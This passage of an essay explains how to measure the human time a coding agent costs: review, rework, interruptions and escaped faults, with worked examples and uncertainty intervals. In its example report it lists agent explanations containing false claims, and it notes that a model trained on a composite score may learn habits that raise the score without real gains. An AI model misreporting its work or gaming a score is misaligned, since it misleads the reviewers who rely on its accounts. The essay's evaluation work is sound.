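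The formula can also test the claim in *The End of Code Review* that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Suppose 24% of A's changes are faulty and reviewers miss a quarter of those, which gives the 6% in the table. If the team merged every change without review, it would save 52.5 minutes of review and rework per task, but faults would escape in another 18% of tasks. Review therefore saves time overall if an escaped fault takes up more than 52.5 / 0.18, or about 292 minutes, so at 300 minutes the saving is small. This leaves out any later benefit from the rework, such as code that is easier to extend.

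*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a similar sum in money: the cost of review, plus the chance of rejection times the cost of rework, plus the bills for the AI model and its infrastructure. El-Ramly has not yet tested this sum on real projects. It also has no term for faults that review misses, so reviewers who approved everything unread would appear to cost nothing. A separate table sets the amount of oversight according to risk, but it only partly guards against this problem.

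### The agent's own bill

Running the agent also costs money, but often little compared with the time of the people who work with it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), where agents repaired rule violations in pull requests, the average cost per change ranged from $0.06 for Sonnet 5.5 working alone to $1.73 for Fable 5.1 with an external checker. That difference equals less than two minutes of work for an engineer who costs $60 an hour. Longer tasks can cost far more. In one of El-Ramly's invented examples, a complex feature uses $35 of model time and $118 of human time.

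Evaluators should take the agent's cost from invoices. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) reports that the tools cost $69 in total, against 35.2 hours of human work. The agent ran on a flat-rate subscription, so the number of tokens did not affect the bill. The paper's first cost analysis multiplied token counts by published prices, which led to the wrong conclusion that the choice of model drove the cost.

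### What an escaped fault costs

The 300 minutes in the example might be far too low. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams of people and agents and found that escaped bugs cost more than either the developers or the agents. In the simulation, the cost of a bug depends on its severity and the type of system.

| Escaped bug | Share of bugs | Simple web application | Enterprise system | Safety-critical system |
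|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49% | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| Major | 44% | $25,000 | $300,000 | $7 million |
| Security | 7% | $48,000 | $1 million | $120 million |

For the simple web application, the average bug costs about $14,400, or 14,400 minutes at $60 an hour. At that cost, hand work becomes the option with by far the lowest total in the worked comparison, at 358 minutes compared with 618 for B and 929 for A.

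Those prices are probably too high for most teams. The $25,000 is an estimate for an hour of downtime, so the simulation treats 44% of escaped bugs as if each caused an hour of downtime. That share comes from severity labels in open-source projects, where a bug can count as major without taking anything offline. The finding that escaped bugs dominate therefore depends partly on the prices Herbold chose.

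Capable agents still usually beat human-only teams in the simulation, largely because Herbold assumes that the agents introduce fewer bugs. A mid-level developer introduces 0.12 bugs per feature, while the two more capable grades of agent introduce 0.05 and 0.03. Herbold derived the agents' rates from their failures on SWE-bench Verified and calls the rates optimistic. Because they treat a benchmark pass rate as a measure of bugs, a team can't use the simulation to find out whether its own agent introduces fewer bugs than its engineers.

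A team can use its own records to get better estimates of the time lost to a fault. It could take 20 past incidents, add up the time that engineers, support staff and customers lost to each, and use the average. It should include minor faults that never became incidents, or the average will be too high.

### How GDPval counted review and redo time

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional work across 44 occupations. Its time analysis covers only some of the terms above, but it uses measured times. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, assumed that an expert tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

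expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the expert's review time, *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task, and *w* is the model's win rate, or how often graders preferred its work to a human expert's. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work, by their own validated estimates, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected time, *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*, is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

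Dividing an expert's 404 minutes by GPT-5's 4.5 makes GPT-5 look 90 times as fast. When the time spent reviewing and redoing its work is included, it is only 1.12 times as fast. The figure for the older GPT-4o is 0.87, so trying it first would have slowed experts down. These models are out of date, but the size of the correction shows why such comparisons should include review time.

The calculation probably overstates how much work experts would have to redo, because an output that lost to an expert's might still have been usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing outputs, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only that share of the losing outputs, the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 185. Similarly, a code change can be good enough to merge even if a colleague's would be better.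 The formula also counts the full 404 minutes for every redo, although people can often repair part of an output.

In a second calculation, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which takes (*M* + *R*) / *w*, or about 291 minutes, on average. This assumes that every task has the same 39% chance of success. If half the tasks had a 68% chance and half had 10%, the average win rate would still be 39%, but the expected time would be about 650 minutes, because the difficult tasks would need ten attempts each on average. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula can also overestimate the time, since an expert would improve the instructions between attempts and review faster with practice. A coding team can avoid both problems by averaging the minutes actually spent on each task.

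The analysis leaves out the time spent reviewing human work and the chance that this work is also unusable. Both omissions favour the human. It also doesn't count interruptions, because the tasks came with full instructions and the model had one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes too. Graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, or somewhat under 2% of all its outputs. The try-once method saves about $54 per task, so if reviewers caught none of these mistakes, an average cost of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving.

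### Carrying uncertainty through the sum

The total is an estimate because each of its terms is an estimate. A bootstrap is the most reliable way to calculate its uncertainty. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the study, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the difference between the agents. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Drawing whole tasks matters because the terms are related. For example, a sprawling change takes longer to review and is more likely to need rework. If a few reviewers judged all the changes, the evaluator should draw reviewers at random as well.

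A simpler calculation that treats the terms as independent shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the team tried each agent on 100 tasks, and a panel later found every escaped fault. With invented but plausible variation in the times, the results might be:

| Term | A minus B, minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 12 | 2.9 |
| Rework | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Interruptions | 6 | 1.4 |
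| Escaped faults | 6 | 9.2 |
| Total | 28.5 | 10.9 |

The standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of its parts' squared standard errors. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 50 minutes, so B very likely takes less time overall. Escaped faults account for only a fifth of the difference but almost three quarters of its variance, because the comparison depends on six faults in one group and four in the other. Timing reviews more precisely would hardly narrow the interval, so the team would do better to study more faulty changes.

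This interval covers only sampling error and is still calculated on the assumption that a fault costs 300 minutes. The evaluator should repeat the whole calculation at several fault costs, such as 100, 300 and 3,000 minutes, and publish all the results.

When several agents have similar results, naming a single winner is misleading. Herbold simulated the best candidate teams 1,000 times each and reported every team whose cost interval overlapped the cheapest team's. An evaluator can do the same with agents, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear. Calculating an interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

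### What an average hides

Agent A's 18 minutes per task for escaped faults is an average. In 94 tasks out of 100, escaped faults take no time, and in the other six they take an average of 300 minutes. Two agents can also have the same average with very different risks. If one leaves a 300-minute fault in 4% of tasks and another leaves a 12,000-minute fault in 0.1%, both average 12 minutes per task. But a study of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of including none of the second agent's faults, and would then underestimate that agent's average by 12 minutes.

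Using the median loss instead of the mean makes this worse. Herbold used medians for security bugs in the two less critical kinds of system because a few incidents are enormously expensive. A median reasonably describes an ordinary incident, but calculating an expected cost requires the mean, which includes those enormous losses.

An evaluator should report the most expensive tasks alongside the average cost and describe every severe fault individually. Some faults, such as deleting customers' records, may rule an agent out whatever its average cost. A team should write down which faults would do so before the study, since agreeing on them will be harder once somebody has a favourite agent.

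### Who pays the minutes

The total also doesn't show who does the work. When the team switches from writing code by hand to using agent A, the engineer who would have written the change saves 60 minutes, but the reviewer's time rises from 10 minutes to 30. At ten tasks a day, review grows from under two hours to five with agent A, or to three with agent B. Reviewers could fall behind even as the total falls, and a reviewer who reads code for five hours a day is likely to miss more faults than one who reads for two.

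El-Ramly's model uses one hourly rate for everyone, although the paper suggests splitting the cost where reviewers are paid differently. Qualified reviewers may also be scarce. A team may have twenty people who can direct an agent but only two who understand the team's billing code. If a reviewer's minute counts double, agent A takes 112.5 weighted minutes, B takes 72 and hand work takes 86. The order stays the same, but A falls much further behind.

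Some of the people who spend or lose time because of an agent's code have no say in the choice of agent, such as an unpaid maintainer who reviews a stranger's change, or the clerk and customers affected by Tom's escaped fault. The evaluator should report minutes for each group before adding them up, so readers can apply their own weights.

### Composite scores for readable code

A composite score is meant to replace separate measurements of each cost with a rating of the code itself. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) introduces the Human-Centric Composite Score, which combines readability, adherence to the developer's style and ease of review. The paper also presents PairEval, a benchmark of 1,800 realistic coding tasks with style profiles and review annotations from 120 developers.

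The idea has a precedent in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023), in which 49 experienced programmers rated generated code. They considered some of it valuable even though it failed its tests. A pass rate gives such code zero, but the cost formula can account for its value because a nearly correct change needs little rework.

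Any composite score depends on its weights. Suppose one model scores 90 for readability, 60 for style and 60 for ease of review, and another scores 60, 70 and 75. With equal weights, the first model wins by 70 to 68. If ease of review counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the second wins by 70 to 67.5. Equal weights are also a choice. One defensible method is to time some reviews and choose the weights that make the score best predict review minutes. In the cost formula, most of the weights are measured times, which leaves less to choose.

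Across six families of models, the composite correlated at 0.92 with pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at its first attempt. This is some reason not to measure the composite separately, since models that pass more tests also tend to write more readable code. Pass@1 accounts for about 85% of the variation in the composite (0.92²), and a team choosing between a strong model and a much weaker one would rarely pick the worse one by looking at pass rates alone.

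With only six models, however, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. Even if the true correlation were 0.92, a model whose pass rate was half a standard deviation below another's would have the higher composite score about one time in five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had the highest composite score of the models without extra training but not the highest pass@1. The composite also doesn't measure interruptions, so a high correlation with it can't show that pass rate predicts total human cost.

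The strongest evidence for the composite score comes from a study with people. Code optimised for the score took 28% less time to review, and the share of defects that reviewers found rose by 15 percentage points, so the time saved probably did not come from skimming. If agent A's code improved by the same amounts, review would take 21.6 minutes and escaped faults would fall from 6% to 2.4%. Including the time to repair the extra faults caught, A's total would drop from 82.5 minutes to about 65, which is less than writing the code by hand. More of that saving comes from catching faults than from faster review.

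Training a model on preferences based on the composite score raised that score by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by only one percentage point, so the composite is useful to developers who want to improve a model. But after such training, a high score may partly reflect habits the model learned because they raise the score, so an independent evaluation should still time real reviews.

### A minimum report

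An evaluation of a coding agent should publish at least the following. The example entries continue the invented study of agent A.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, settings and permission mode | Agent A, default settings, approval required for new packages |
| Tasks and reviewers | 100 bug fixes in one billing program, 8 reviewers |
| Pass rate | 80% |
| Active review time | Mean 30 minutes, median 22, longest 140 |
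| Rejected changes, with reasons | 50: 18 faulty, 26 below the project's standards, 6 acceptable |
| Rework per rejected change | 45 minutes |
| Interruptions | 2 per finished task, 6 minutes each, 40% needed |
| Explanations with a false claim | 22% |
| Faulty changes that reviewers missed | 6 of 24; most expensive 900 minutes |
| Total human cost | 82.5 minutes (95% interval 66 to 99) |
| Fault cost at which the choice changes | Hand work is cheaper above 137.5 minutes |
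| Minutes by group | Reviewers 30, repairers 22.5, people directing the agent 12, everyone affected by faults 18 |
| Running cost per task | From invoices |

The comparison should include work done by hand, because even the agent with the lowest total of five can take more time than it saves. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) does this by treating a human expert as one more way of solving each problem and taking the cheapest option. A team can do the same for each kind of task, and might find that it should use agent B for bug fixes but write database changes by hand.

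### The smallest useful study

A team with little time can compare two agents using 20 recently finished tasks. It restores the code to its state before each fix, deletes the later history, and has both agents attempt every task. Four reviewers who didn't work on the original fixes each review ten of the 40 changes, five from each agent and never two for the same task. They aren't told which agent wrote each change. After each review, they record how long it took, their verdict, and the reason for it. At an average of 24 minutes per review, this takes each reviewer four hours.

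The team then times the repair of five randomly chosen rejected changes from each agent, which adds about seven hours in total, and counts the agents' requests during the runs. If the difference in review time on the same task has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the average difference over 20 tasks has a margin of error of about ±9 minutes. That is small enough to detect the 12-minute gap between A and B. Ten tasks would be too few, because the margin would be about ±14 minutes.

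Twenty tasks are far too few to estimate the rate of escaped faults. Even if none turned up, the true rate could be as high as 14%. As a rough check, a colleague can instead seed two faults in each reviewer's queue. If reviewers miss five of the eight seeded faults, the true miss rate is probably at least a quarter, and the team should improve its reviewing before it compares agents.

For the final choice, the team can leave faults out of the sum and calculate how many minutes a fault would have to add to change the result. Without faults, B's total is 22.5 minutes per task lower than A's. If A's changes left escaped faults in two fewer tasks per hundred than B's, A would have the lower total only if a fault added more than 1,125 minutes, or nearly 19 hours.
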